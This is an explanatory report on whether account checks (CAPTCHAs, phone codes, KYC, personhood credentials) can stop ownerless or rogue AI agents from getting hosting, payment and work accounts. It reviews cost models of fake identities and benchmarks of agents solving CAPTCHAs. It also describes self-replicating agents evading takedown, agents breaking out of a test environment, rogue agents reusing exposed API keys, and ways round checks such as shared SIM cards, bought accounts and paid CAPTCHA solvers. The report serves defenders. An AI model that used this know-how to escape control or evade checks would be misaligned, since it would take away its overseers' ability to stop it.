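# Identity verification and account controls as barriers to rogue AI agents online

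## Why an ownerless AI agent needs accounts, and what account checks test

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks on a computer. It browses websites, writes and runs code, sends messages and operates other software, sometimes for hours without human intervention. An agent usually has a principal, the person or organisation it acts for and who is responsible for what it does. The principal also supplies what the agent needs to run, including a server, access to a model and a card to pay for both. An ownerless agent keeps running with no person or organisation directing it or taking responsibility for it. It has to get these resources some other way, and most of them require an account.

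An account control is any check a service makes before opening an account or letting one stay open. Examples include puzzles on sign-up forms, codes sent to phones, and passport checks. Companies built these controls to stop spammers, fraudsters and money launderers, who are people or work for people. How well they would work against an AI agent with no owner is a separate question, and much of the evidence is indirect.

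*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of an ownerless agent. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. Such an agent works without real-time oversight, obtains enough money and computing power to do without a fixed sponsor, and changes its methods when its surroundings change. It can also move or copy itself between machines, so no single party can easily shut it down.

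Few systems would have all of these properties at once, so the paper sets out four levels. At Level 1 a human sponsor provides the accounts, the computing and the means of payment, and revoking the credentials ends the matter. A Level 2 agent controls its own funds and covers its costs. Its expected revenue over some period, E[R], meets the condition

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

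where inference is the cost of running the model and retries are the money wasted on failed attempts. At Level 3 the agent starts copies of itself on new machines, and the lineage survives as long as copies start faster than defenders remove them, which Qu and colleagues write as λ(spawn) > λ(takedown). Level 4 adds the ability to rewrite its own tools and strategies as platforms change their rules.

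Accounts matter most at Level 2. The agent has money, but it still runs on one particular host or through one identity-gated account, which Qu and colleagues call a "choke point". Whoever closes that account stops the agent, regardless of its balance. Copying itself helps only if the agent can keep obtaining places to run. An agent that can pay for ten servers but cannot open a second hosting account is still at Level 2.

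Something close to Level 2 already exists commercially. On iLands, a platform that opened in July 2026, agents pay for their own activity in credits, at roughly a thousand to the dollar, and look for paid work by email. An agent that runs out of credits goes dormant until it gets more. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026) describes paying one of these agents for an article through a card payment link. But the agents are not ownerless. PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026) names the company that runs the platform, and that company could presumably switch any of them off.

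An ownerless agent is different from a rogue agent, which acts against the wishes of its developer or operator. The AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional illustrates the difference with a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents were rogue but not ownerless, because their weights (the numbers that make up the model) never left OpenAI's machines and OpenAI could have cut the power. Conversely, an ownerless agent might do lawful work and harm nobody. It also need not have escaped. The newsletter's author reports meeting well-funded people who intend to release such agents on purpose, and *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes, as a design goal, agents whose identities and wallets are independent of any human operator.

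### How accounts depend on one another

An agent starting from nothing would meet the checks in a rough order, because each service relies on accounts that the customer already holds.

The agent first needs an email account, which supplies a login name, a place to receive confirmation links and a way to recover a lost password. Opening one may require a phone number. According to Google's *Verify your account*, the company sometimes requires a code sent by text or call before it will create an account. Many later services also ask for a phone number.

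The agent next needs a means of payment, both to spend money and to receive it. At this stage, the checks start to concern legal identity. PayPal's *How do I confirm my identity?* calls for proof of legal name and date of birth, and warns that customers who decline may lose the ability to send or receive money. Qu and colleagues therefore expect agents to rely on cryptocurrency, because controlling a wallet requires a cryptographic key but no bank's approval. Cryptocurrency works only with sellers who accept it, but some sellers of computing and model access do.

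A hosting account, through which an agent rents the computer it runs on, requires everything described above. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, asks a new customer for an email address, contact details, a payment method and a billing address, then sends a code to their phone, sometimes with a CAPTCHA. According to documentation that AWS (2025) drafted for its European cloud, the company uses the email address for sign-in and account recovery, and the phone number to verify identity and confirm who owns the account.

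Freelance work is the most obvious lawful source of income, and it has the strictest checks of the options considered here. Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, may require a government photo ID, a phone code, and a short video call or photo to match the face to the profile. The name on the ID must also match the name on the withdrawal method and the tax records. This last rule is harder to get around than any single check because it ties separate accounts to one person, so a phone number from one source and a bank account from another are not enough.

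In one agent's report, other obstacles came before identity verification. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published an email from a sender describing itself as an autonomous instance of the Claude model, with a server, $4.75 in a crypto wallet and 24 hours to turn that into $10. The sender said identity verification had blocked it "zero times in twenty hours". CAPTCHAs, distrust of its data-centre internet address and minimum account ages had stopped it earlier, and the payment and freelance platforms were useless because money takes about two days to settle. This is a single unconfirmed report, and the set-up explains much of the result. The deadline ruled out the platforms that check documents, and the agent's instructions forbade it to forge papers or borrow its operator's identity. With a month, it would have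 met Upwork's ID check. Still, the report suggests that agents meet simpler checks before identity verification, and that those checks may block many of their attempts.

### What each check tests

A service that wants to keep out unwanted accounts may check any of four things: whether a human is present, whether that person has already signed up under another name, what the person's legal identity is, or who will be held responsible if the account does harm. A check that establishes one of these may not establish the others.

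A CAPTCHA is a challenge meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters or picking out pictures. It tests only whether a human is present at that moment. Risk-based bot detection has the same aim but often shows no puzzle. Instead, the service scores each visitor on signals from the browser, the account and the visitor's behaviour, and blocks or challenges those with bad scores. Neither method shows whether the same person has returned fifty times. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, considered both methods inadequate on their own against capable AI, because both depend on things that machines do badly, and there are fewer and fewer of those.

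Phone verification proves access to a phone number, usually through a one-time code sent by text message. Services treat this as a sign that a real person is present and as a loose limit on how many accounts one person can open. Google caps the number of accounts that each phone number can create. It also suggests that a user whose number fails try a friend's or relative's, so the number does not establish who the user is. Adler and colleagues argue more generally that phone numbers and email addresses are not scarce enough to show that one account holder is distinct from another. SIM farms, which are equipment that holds many SIM cards at once, exploit this lack of scarcity.

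Proof of personhood tests uniqueness directly, using a credential that shows its holder is a real and unique person without necessarily revealing who. It is mainly meant to stop Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many participants. In Adler and colleagues' version, an issuer gives each person at most one credential, after an offline step such as appearing in person. The holder then proves possession to a website cryptographically. Each site sees a different pseudonym, so sites cannot link their records even if they collude with the issuer, but a site can still recognise a second sign-up or a returning banned user. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, proposed handing out such tokens at gatherings where each attendee receives one, and argued that they would limit mass sign-ups far better than CAPTCHAs do. The weak point is trust in the issuer. *SoK: The Ghost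 Trilemma* (2023) argues that no outside verifier in a decentralised system can establish with certainty a user's sentience, location and uniqueness all together while preserving privacy. A credential also does not show that the person who enrolled is the one now at the keyboard, which is why Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire or require renewed proof.

KYC, short for "know your customer", is the duty or practice of establishing a customer's legal identity. It comes from finance, where its purpose is to detect money laundering and fraud. Online, it often means comparing a photograph of an identity document with a live image of a face. Checks on business customers go deeper. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, sketched what cloud companies might collect from buyers of large-scale computing and check against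 government registries: proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the birth dates, home addresses and ID numbers of the people who ultimately own the firm. If the identity established is correct, KYC implies that a human exists, but it does not by itself limit that person to one account, and it reveals little about who uses the account afterwards.

A registered-principal requirement lets an agent use a service only if a verified person or company is on record as responsible for it. Unlike the other controls, it allows the user to be a machine. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this "thin" identity, meaning that every action an AI takes can be traced to a human principal, and they compare it to KYC. A registration scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would likewise link each agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that set out the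 agent's authority. An ownerless agent cannot honestly meet such a requirement because it has no responsible person or company to name.

Actual services mix these purposes. Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* lists several checks, including a text-message code, a check on the user's device, a selfie video and a government ID. Google uses the last two partly to find out whether the person has broken its rules under another account, which tests uniqueness more than name. An existing account can also vouch for the new one, and Google may restrict both if the new one misbehaves. This makes somebody answer for harm in a limited way, although the vouching account can be another one belonging to the same user.

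### Four routes to an account

An agent could create an account itself by passing or evading the service's checks. It could buy or rent one that somebody else opened, or steal an account or its credentials. A willing human could also let it keep or borrow one.

An agent can steal access to an account without using a login page. Fortune (2026) reported a researcher's finding that rogue agents were searching the open web for exposed API keys, the passcodes that software uses to access an account, and reusing them. The rightful owners had already passed any sign-up checks.

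The willing human may be a friend, an admirer, a person the agent has hired, or a former owner. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical engineer who gives a coding agent a wallet, $50 and the goal of earning money on Upwork, then walks away. If the engineer opened the Upwork account, every document on file is genuine. Whether that agent is ownerless is debatable, since a name remains on record, but nobody is directing it and the engineer may not know it is still running.

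A sign-up check directly affects only the creation of accounts. It affects bought accounts indirectly, because the seller had to pass the check and will charge for doing so. It does not prevent the use of a stolen key or of an account lent by someone who passed the check honestly. Later checks cover more cases. Upwork periodically re-verifies some freelancers and may put an account on hold if the freelancer does not respond within seven days. This would catch a thief or buyer who cannot match the account holder's face, but a lender who is still willing can pass the check again.

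### What would count as success for a defender

An account check succeeds most clearly when it refuses an agent outright. On Upwork, a freelancer who does not complete a requested verification cannot submit proposals or withdraw earnings, so an agent that cannot complete one loses its income. Hyperdimensional questions whether refusing every ownerless agent would be wise, because an agent shut out of lawful work has more reason to turn to crime. It would prefer to give agents persistent identifiers, then blacklist offenders and freeze their assets. This would require an identification system that, as it concedes, nobody is close to having.

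A control that doesn't stop an agent from getting accounts can still make them more expensive. Failed attempts and replacements for banned accounts both add to the retry costs in Qu and colleagues' break-even condition. Even a modest increase may be too much for an agent that barely covers its server bill, while one that makes its money from fraud might be barely affected.

A control can also slow an agent's spread. If every new copy needs its own hosting account and each account takes days to obtain, the agent multiplies more slowly and takedowns have a chance to keep up. Qu and colleagues claim, without measurements, that centralised control affects "prevalence, not existence", because agents can scatter across providers and countries. They thus accept that control can reduce prevalence, and most defenders would be glad to settle for low prevalence. But they argue that even a few such agents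 could do disproportionate damage, as early malware did.

Lastly, account checks can succeed by leaving a trail to follow after the agent has got in. Cloud companies already collect customers' names, billing addresses, card data, internet addresses and device identifiers, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). If the agent used a stolen account, the name on file belongs to a victim, but if someone lent it the account, that person can be questioned and perhaps held liable. In both cases the host's records can show which machine to switch off, though a copy running with another provider would keep going.

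## Models of what an identity requirement costs an attacker

### Why identities need an issuer or a price

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether a computer on a network can tell that two unfamiliar participants are distinct. He was writing about peer-to-peer systems, in which users' machines store files or run calculations for one another. These systems guard against a dishonest machine by giving the same job to several machines, which offers no protection if one machine is posing as all of them.

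Douceur's model favours the defender by assuming that every message arrives within a fixed time, nobody can flood the network, and everyone can use encryption to talk privately. Dishonest participants may do whatever their computing power allows, and honest ones have no trusted authority to identify the others. Without such an authority, Douceur argues, two strangers can directly prove that they are separate participants only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as solving two computing puzzles in the time a single machine needs for one.

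Four short proofs show that testing participants' resources does little to stop an attacker from holding many identities. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants, rounded down, because a test cannot require more than the weakest can supply. If the tests are not all simultaneous, the attacker can reuse the same resources for each one and pass as any number of participants. Letting accepted participants vouch for newcomers helps only until the attacker controls enough accepted identities to supply all the required vouchers, after which it can add as many identities as it likes. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even a very weak attacker can pass the tests of each group under a different name. For example, if a newcomer needs ten vouchers, the attacker can use 1,000 honest participants as 100 groups of ten and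 get 100 names accepted.

The defender can avoid these results only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone else simultaneously, and the rule requires more participants to vouch for an identity than there are dishonest participants. Douceur thought these conditions were unrealistic for any large system.

The proof about successive tests also applies to commercial websites. Unlike a peer-to-peer network, a commercial website has an operator who can refuse anyone, but the operator has no direct knowledge of the strangers who sign up, and they sign up at different times. Anyone who can pass one CAPTCHA can therefore come back and pass another.

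One solution is an issuer that vouches for each identity. Douceur noted that many systems without an official issuer had an unofficial one. For example, a system that tells machines apart by their internet addresses relies on the bodies that allocate those addresses, and may fail if those bodies change their practice. Phone verification similarly makes phone companies the unofficial issuers. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) traced 24% of the phone-verified accounts that Google had disabled for abuse to internet phone services, some of which gave numbers away. The market price of phone-verified Google accounts fell by 30–40% and recovered after Google restricted these numbers.

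Defenders who cannot prevent false identities can still make them expensive. Margolin and Levine (2008), in *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack*, argue that an attack is worthwhile only when the ratio of the value of the attacker's goal to the cost of an identity exceeds a threshold, which varies by application. An attack that nobody can prevent may therefore still lose money. To use this rule, a defender has to know what an identity costs, which is hard to establish.

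### The Ghost Trilemma and the cost of a troll farm

Douceur's result concerns only whether identities are distinct. The Ghost Trilemma of Mukherjee, Ravi and colleagues (2023) covers three properties: sentience (a human is at the controls), location (the human is where they claim to be) and uniqueness (the human is not sharing or faking credentials). They prove that no verifier can be sure of all three at once in a network that anyone may join, where messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive and there is no honest majority and no trusted party.

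The proof of the trilemma is only a sketch. Without a trusted party, participants must agree among themselves on whether a user passed, and a known result in distributed computing rules out guaranteed agreement when some of them may lie. But the first step requires such agreement even to check sentience alone, so the argument seems to rule out a check that the paper elsewhere treats as possible for a decentralised system. Mukherjee and colleagues concede that the proof is incomplete and call the trilemma a rule of thumb.

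The practical reasons are more persuasive. Network location tests measure how long signals take to travel, and humans cannot respond that quickly. A device in the right place can therefore handle the timing while a person elsewhere solves the puzzle. A proof of uniqueness also remains valid after the human check that accompanied it, so its owner can sell it the next day, as the holder of a personhood credential could.

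Mukherjee and colleagues then designed a check that does use trusted parties, and estimated the cost of beating it. A user receives a code by post, takes it to a branch of a chain store, shows identity papers to an employee, and gives a fingerprint or accepts an ink mark on the skin. Each person may verify two accounts per platform. For the attacker, they imagined a troll farm on the scale of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which posted about 10.4 million tweets in two years. At an assumed 70 tweets per account per month, such a troll farm would need about 6,200 accounts.

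Hiring 6,200 real people to verify one account each, at $1,000 per weekly visit, would cost about $25 million a month. The farm could instead give 3,100 hired people false identities with two accounts each. This would cost about $16 million a month if the check relied on credit cards, or about $17 million if it relied on home addresses, which the farm would have to rent. The agency's actual operating costs were about $1.25 million a month, so the check would make its work more than ten times as expensive. Mukherjee and colleagues still thought a government could afford it.

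Most of the $25 million is wages. Under the address check, each false identity costs $5,500 a month, including $4,000 in pay. Mukherjee and colleagues based that pay on average American earnings rather than on what people charge to lend an identity. If people would make the weekly trip for $50, the total would fall to about $1.2 million, roughly what the agency was already spending. The number of accounts is just as uncertain. If each account posted 138 tweets a month, the paper's figure for a prolific user, the agency would need half as many accounts.

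The estimate also assumes that nobody breaks into the system. Mukherjee and colleagues put the price of spyware or an unpublished software flaw at no more than $1 million, and acknowledge that breaking in could be much cheaper. Finally, they assume that the thousandth identity costs as much as the first.

### When one phone number serves several accounts

That last assumption often fails. A service that asks for a phone number with every account intends the attacker to need a new number each time. But if it accepts the same number five times, the attacker can buy one number and open five accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) name this saving in *Identity Amortization* and work out when it occurs and how large it can get.

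In their simplest model, one unit of a resource, such as a SIM card, costs K and can serve up to m identities. Each identity also has a cost c that it cannot share, such as the cost of solving its own CAPTCHA. For g identities,

separate cost = g(K + c)

shared cost = K⌈g/m⌉ + gc

where the brackets mean rounding up, because nobody can buy part of a SIM card. As g grows, the ratio of the first cost to the second approaches

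(K + c) / (K/m + c)

A defender who assumes that the attacker pays full price for every account overestimates the attacker's bill by up to this error factor. The factor is at most m, and equals m only when c is zero. When c is large compared with K, sharing saves the attacker little.

Maleki and colleagues apply the model to phone-verified Google accounts, using prices that Thomas and colleagues published in 2014. A verification code cost $0.14 and worked for one account. SIM cards bought in bulk cost between $0.14 and $0.42 each. An email account and a human-solved CAPTCHA together added $0.0057 per account. They set the sharing capacity at five because phone numbers with five or more accounts were behind 58% of the abusive accounts in the Google data. The cost of 1,000 accounts is then as follows.

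| Method | Phone cost | CAPTCHAs and email | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code per account | $140.00 | $5.70 | $145.70 |
| Five accounts per SIM card, at $0.42 a card | $84.00 | $5.70 | $89.70 |
| Five accounts per SIM card, at $0.14 a card | $28.00 | $5.70 | $33.70 |

Dividing the first total by each of the other two gives error factors of 1.6 and 4.3. The prices are more than a decade old, and Maleki and colleagues use them because they found no later study that reports all the inputs together. Replacing only the code prices with 2024–25 averages gives factors between about 1.2 and 4.3.

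The 1.6 does not come from the simple formula, which would give 4.7 for a $0.42 card. Nobody who wanted a single account would buy that card when a code costs $0.14. With several resources on offer, Maleki and colleagues therefore compare sharing with the cheapest way to get one account, and the factor becomes

E = (K_min + c) / (ρ* + c)

where K_min is the price of the cheapest resource that will serve one identity, and ρ* is the lowest price per identity when a resource is filled to capacity. (This ρ* has nothing to do with Douceur's ρ.) Here K_min is $0.14 and ρ* is $0.42 divided by five, or $0.084.

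The cheapest phone-verified Google accounts on the market at the time sold for $0.085 each, well below the $0.1457 it would have cost to make an account with its own number. Sellers must have been reusing numbers across accounts or getting them from somewhere cheaper, such as free internet phone services, but the price alone is not enough to tell which.

### Removing the discount

Sharing a resource saves money only above a certain number of accounts. A $0.42 card costs as much as three $0.14 codes, so it saves money from the fourth account onwards. A $0.14 card saves money from the second. In general, the saving starts at ⌊K/K_min⌋ + 1 accounts, where K is the price of the shareable resource and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If there are several such resources, the saving starts at the lowest of their thresholds.

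A service can therefore remove the discount by capping the number of accounts per phone number just below that point. With $0.42 cards the cap is three, since a card shared by three accounts costs $0.14 per account, the same as a code. With $0.14 cards it is one. Maleki and colleagues compared such a cap with several price rises for an attacker who wants 60 accounts and switches to the cheapest method after each change. Scaled up to 1,000 accounts, with cards at $0.42, their results are:

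| Change | Attacker's bill for 1,000 accounts | Honest user's cost for one | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $89.70 | $0.146 | 1.62 |
| Codes cost $0.01 more | $89.70 | $0.156 | 1.74 |
| SIM cards cost $0.01 more | $91.70 | $0.146 | 1.59 |
| Unshared cost c rises by $0.01 | $99.70 | $0.156 | 1.56 |
| Cap of four accounts per number | $110.70 | $0.146 | 1.32 |
| Cap of three accounts per number | $145.70 | $0.146 | 1.00 |

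Making codes more expensive is the worst choice, because honest users use them and the attacker doesn't. Raising c affects every account equally, but c would have to rise from under a cent to about 20 cents to bring the factor down to 1.2, and an honest user would then pay 2.3 times as much. The cap costs a person with one account nothing. It inconveniences a family that shares a phone, but the model does not include that inconvenience. Google does not publish its cap.

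Still, the cap can at most restore the full price, which is under 15 cents an account. Correcting a fourfold error matters little at that price, though it would matter a great deal if the intended barrier were $50.

Caps can also be loosened. Tor, an anonymity network that runs on volunteers' servers, limits how many servers may share one internet address, and in 2023 it raised the limit from two to eight. Maleki and colleagues considered an attacker who wants to run a quarter of the servers that hold Tor's directory of hidden sites. The attacker would have needed 469 addresses under the old limit and 118 under the new one. They calculate that the change made the attack between 8% and 72% cheaper, depending on the price of an address relative to the cost of running a server. They found no documented figure for that ratio. The network later grew, which raised the cost of the attack, but at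 most price ratios it remained cheaper than before the change.

The size of the discount for an ownerless agent depends on what the agent is trying to do. There is no discount if it wants one hosting account, because g is one, but the discount applies in full if it is copying itself and each copy needs an account. A single number may also open an email account, a hosting account and a freelance account with three companies, none of which sees the accounts at the other two. Maleki and colleagues leave this kind of sharing to future work, and it may matter more to an agent than opening many accounts at one service.

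### Costs that an attacker pays only once

An attacker may also have to spend money before it can pass a check at all, for instance on developing software. Porobov (2026), in *The Price of Forgery*, separates this from the cost of each identity. In his formula, the price at which forging an identity becomes attractive is

price of forgery = cost per identity + (fixed costs + profit) / n

where n is the number of identities that the attacker can sell or use. Suppose that a program costs $10,000 to develop and then passes a check for $1 each time. Leaving profit aside, an identity costs $101 if the attacker makes 100 of them, and $1.10 if it makes 100,000. A check can thus be expensive for a lone agent and cheap for a large operation, unless the agent can buy or copy a program that somebody else has already paid for.

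Porobov complains that companies learn what their checks cost to defeat through private incidents, and that no shared public figures exist. He proposes measuring the cost with an auction, a protocol he is promoting. An organisation sets up a pool of money and offers a small sum to anyone who passes its check and then permanently gives up the resulting identity. It gradually raises the offer until identities arrive in bulk, and records that offer as the price of forgery. The result depends on the size of the pool, because a pool of $1 million may justify an investment in forgery that a pool of $10 does not. The result also doesn't distinguish forged identities from real people paid to take part, which may be an advantage for a service that only wants to know what an unwanted account costs.

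Porobov's advice to defenders resembles Margolin and Levine's rule that the value of an account should stay below the price of forging one. This works against an attacker who wants profit, but an agent that will stop running without a hosting account might spend everything it has on one.

### Keeping accounts open

These models price the moment of getting an identity. An agent that needs to stay online must also replace the accounts that services close. A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows what this adds. Suppose an attacker keeps n accounts open, pays p for each, and loses each one after L days on average. About n/L accounts close every day, so

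daily upkeep = np/L

For 100 accounts this gives:

| Price per account | Accounts last ten days | Accounts last three days |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $1.00 a day | $3.33 a day |
| $50 | $500 a day | about $1,667 a day |

An attacker's daily cost rises in proportion to both the price of an account and the speed at which the service bans it. Cutting an account's life from ten days to three adds $2.33 a day when accounts are cheap and $1,167 when they are expensive. A service that bans quickly but lets people sign up for ten cents therefore gets little financial deterrence from its moderators' work. A service with strict sign-up checks that takes months to close a bad account also wastes much of the benefit of those checks.

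By the same formula, an account is worth replacing only if it brings in more than p/L a day, which is one cent for the cheap, long-lived account and $16.67 for the expensive, short-lived one. An agent that needs only three accounts would pay three cents a day in the first case and $50 in the second, and $50 a day could easily exceed the rest of its running costs.

In practice, an account's price is related to how long it lasts. Thomas and colleagues bought 2,217 phone-verified Google accounts, and Google disabled 68% of them within a month. If Google disabled accounts at a constant rate, they lasted about 26 days on average, and maintaining 100 of them at the cheapest price would have cost roughly 30 cents a day. But the researchers also found that price reflected quality. A buyer who pays five times as much for accounts that last five times as long spends the same amount per day, so a rise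 in market prices does not by itself show that attackers are worse off.

### What the cost models leave out

Maleki and colleagues assume that the service accepts every identity the attacker pays for. In practice it rejects some, and the attacker still pays for those. If nine out of ten attempts fail, an account costs ten times as much as an attempt. Detection can therefore add much more to the cost of an account than the price of a SIM card does, but its effect is harder to estimate because it changes whenever the service or the attacker improves its software.

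Sharing a SIM card among accounts could cost an attacker more than it saves if a ban on one account closes them all. Suppose that five accounts share a $0.14 card, that each would last ten days on average before being banned, and that a ban on any of them closes all five and makes the number useless. If bans occur independently and at a constant rate, the group lasts only two days on average. Keeping 100 accounts open then costs about $1.69 a day with shared cards, compared with $1.46 with a separate number for each account. This is the extreme case, since a service may miss the connection or hesitate to close five accounts that could belong to one household. But as Maleki and colleagues point out, a shared number is evidence that one party may control the accounts.

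Age and reputation make some accounts more valuable than others. The agent whose email Schneier published reported that minimum account ages had stopped it, and buying more new accounts would not have helped. An owner who loses an account with two years of good reviews loses far more than the sign-up cost. A model with a single price p leaves out these differences, although an attacker can sometimes buy an old account with its history.

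Theft is the biggest problem for these models, because a thief does not pay for the resource. Maleki and colleagues cite Laurie and Clayton, who examined proposals to make email senders spend computing power on each message. They concluded that the proposals would not stop spam, because spammers could use large numbers of hijacked computers, and a requirement high enough to deter them would also burden legitimate senders. Account checks have the same weakness. An agent that finds a working API key on the open web avoids both K and c, and raising either one only makes stealing more attractive than signing up.

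## Experiments on CAPTCHAs and bot detection

Before asking for a phone number or a document, many websites use a CAPTCHA, risk-based bot detection or both to check whether a program is filling in the sign-up form. An agent that opens its own accounts has to get past these checks every time.

In the early history of CAPTCHAs, software mostly beat the puzzles. In 2000, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a distorted-text test that Yahoo used to keep bots out of chat rooms, and two years later a team at Berkeley could read about 30% of its images, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 in *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026). In 2003, Von Ahn and colleagues set out the general principle of building the test on a problem that AI could not yet solve. Google later switched to street photographs, and by 2016 researchers could solve those about 70% of the time. In 2023, Searles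 and colleagues compared human results with published attacks and found that bots got 85–100% of answers right and people 50–85%. A year later, Plesner and colleagues solved the images in Google's reCAPTCHA v2 every time. But Plesner told Live Science, in *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?*, that many of the safeguards concerned how a visitor solved the puzzle. If a network address was used to solve many puzzles, Google made the next ones harder or blocked the address.

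### Whether agents can solve the puzzles

Those attacks used programs written for the purpose. In *HLL* (Humanity's Last Line of Verification), Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight general-purpose agents on ten kinds of CAPTCHA that they had built in a simulator. The tasks included typing distorted text, dragging a slider into line, clicking icons in a given order and reassembling a scrambled picture. The agent worked from an image of the page, which was updated after each click, drag or text entry, until it submitted an answer or ran out of steps or time.

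Every kind of puzzle appeared on a clean page and on a cluttered one, where ordinary web content and decoy buttons surrounded it. Five kinds also had a hard version with tighter tolerances or more confusing pictures. For eight kinds, Song and colleagues ran another version that checked the agent's actions as well as its answer. The five strongest models had these success rates:

| Model | Clean pages | Cluttered pages | Hard versions (five kinds) | Answer only (eight kinds) | Answer and actions (eight kinds) |
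|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 88% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 66% | 26% |
| Grok-4 | 58% | 49% | 9% | 51% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 26% | 6% | 30% | 5% |

The drop on hard versions is larger than it appears in the table, because only five kinds of CAPTCHA had hard versions and Opus found those five easy. It solved 98% of their normal versions and 62% of their hard ones.

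Distorted text is no longer an obstacle, since all five of these models read it correctly at least 97% of the time. Clicking icons in order was the hardest task overall, and even Opus succeeded only 56% of the time. Song and colleagues found in the failed attempts that mid-performing models often identified the right target but clicked in the wrong place, while the strongest models failed mainly on puzzles that require several dependent moves.

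The action checks rejected correct answers that an agent had reached in an implausible way. A slider had to move to its position without jumping, clicks could not all land at the same offset from their targets, and each move in a picture puzzle had to be legal. Opus restored scrambled pictures 97% of the time on clean pages but never under these checks. It could presumably still tell which tiles were out of place, so it probably failed because of how it moved them.

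It is uncertain how much this would help a real website. The rules are part of the simulator, and Song and colleagues did not try to reproduce the full bot detection that commercial services run. They also did not report how often humans passed, which matters because a site cannot use a rule that blocks many of its customers. Some of the scores also look noisy. For instance, GPT-5.4 solved 69% of slider puzzles on clean pages and 100% on cluttered ones.

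General agents also performed below human level in other tests from the same period. According to *CaptchaMind* (2026), the best agents solved about 40% of the puzzles in Open CaptchaWorld, a 2025 benchmark. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 4,000 puzzles of 20 kinds. The models, which included Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer model than the Gemini model in HLL, scored between 49% and 69%, while two human annotators scored 94%.

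A low score can have a cause that is easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model with nine billion parameters, which initially scored 11% and usually failed to press the submit button. After training on 12,000 worked examples, it scored 70.5%, above all three commercial models, and a further round of training raised this to 71.7%. Zhang and colleagues released the model, so others can use it without paying for the training. The software that connects a model to the browser can also cause low scores. On MirrorCAPTCHA, another 2026 benchmark, every agent that used one popular browser framework scored zero on six of the 18 puzzle types. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to fine movements that the framework cannot make.

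All these percentages describe a single attempt, but an agent may get several. Zhang and colleagues' model solved 70.5% of puzzles on a single try and 86% when it had five. Its failures were concentrated on particular puzzles, and four kinds accounted for most of the gap with humans. If the failures had been random, five tries would have brought the model to 99.8%. A site that keeps giving a failed visitor the same difficult kind of puzzle is therefore better protected than one that switches to an easier kind, although people with poor eyesight may find it harder to get through.

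### GPT-6 Astra and the 48-level game

None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026. Within days, Sharif Shamim, a developer at OpenAI, posted that the model had finished all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot" and earned its "human certificate", according to Financial News' *'I'm Not a Robot' (OpenAI Astra)* (2026).

"I'm Not a Robot" is a free satirical game by the developer Neal Agarwal, and no website uses it as a defence. It opens with familiar tests such as picking out stop signs. BGR's *Can You Beat The World's Most Annoying Captcha?* describes later levels in which the player must win at tic-tac-toe, play whack-a-mole and find Waldo in a crowd. Others involve drawing a perfect circle and parking a car. Financial News wrote that most of the levels are in practical use against bots, but this seems unlikely for the later ones. Finishing the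 game does not open an account or show how a commercial bot detector would have rated the visitor.

The result still suggests that HLL's puzzle scores are out of date. Several levels require the kind of controlled movement that agents failed at in HLL, and other tests also show improvement. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which measures whether a model can find the right spot on a screen, Astra scored 92.7%, compared with 76.9% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a rise from 65.7% to 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, in about half the time per task. It is harder to guess whether the newer models would pass HLL's action checks, since finding a target and moving to it in a plausible way are different skills.

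### Paying a service to solve them

An agent that fails a CAPTCHA can pay a solver service to solve it. The service takes the CAPTCHA from the agent's program and sends back a token, which the website accepts as proof of a pass. Some services use software, some use human workers and some use both. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven services that charged between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand solves.

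Ousat and colleagues set up seven login pages, each protected by a version of one of four widely used products: hCaptcha, reCAPTCHA v2, reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile. hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA v2 can show a puzzle. Turnstile runs background checks on the browser, and reCAPTCHA v3 silently gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the default pass mark. The pages had been public for more than eight months so that the products had some normal traffic to learn from. Each service they tested made 100 attempts at every page it claimed to support, and they counted an attempt as a success only if the product vendor's own system accepted the token.

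| Defence | Services offering it | Success rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 | 7 of 7 | 100% | 49–53 seconds |
| Turnstile | 6 of 7 | 100% | 14–17 seconds |
| hCaptcha, easy setting | 2 of 7 | 100% | 55 seconds |
| hCaptcha, hard setting | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% | 93 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0–63%, average 23% | 18 seconds |

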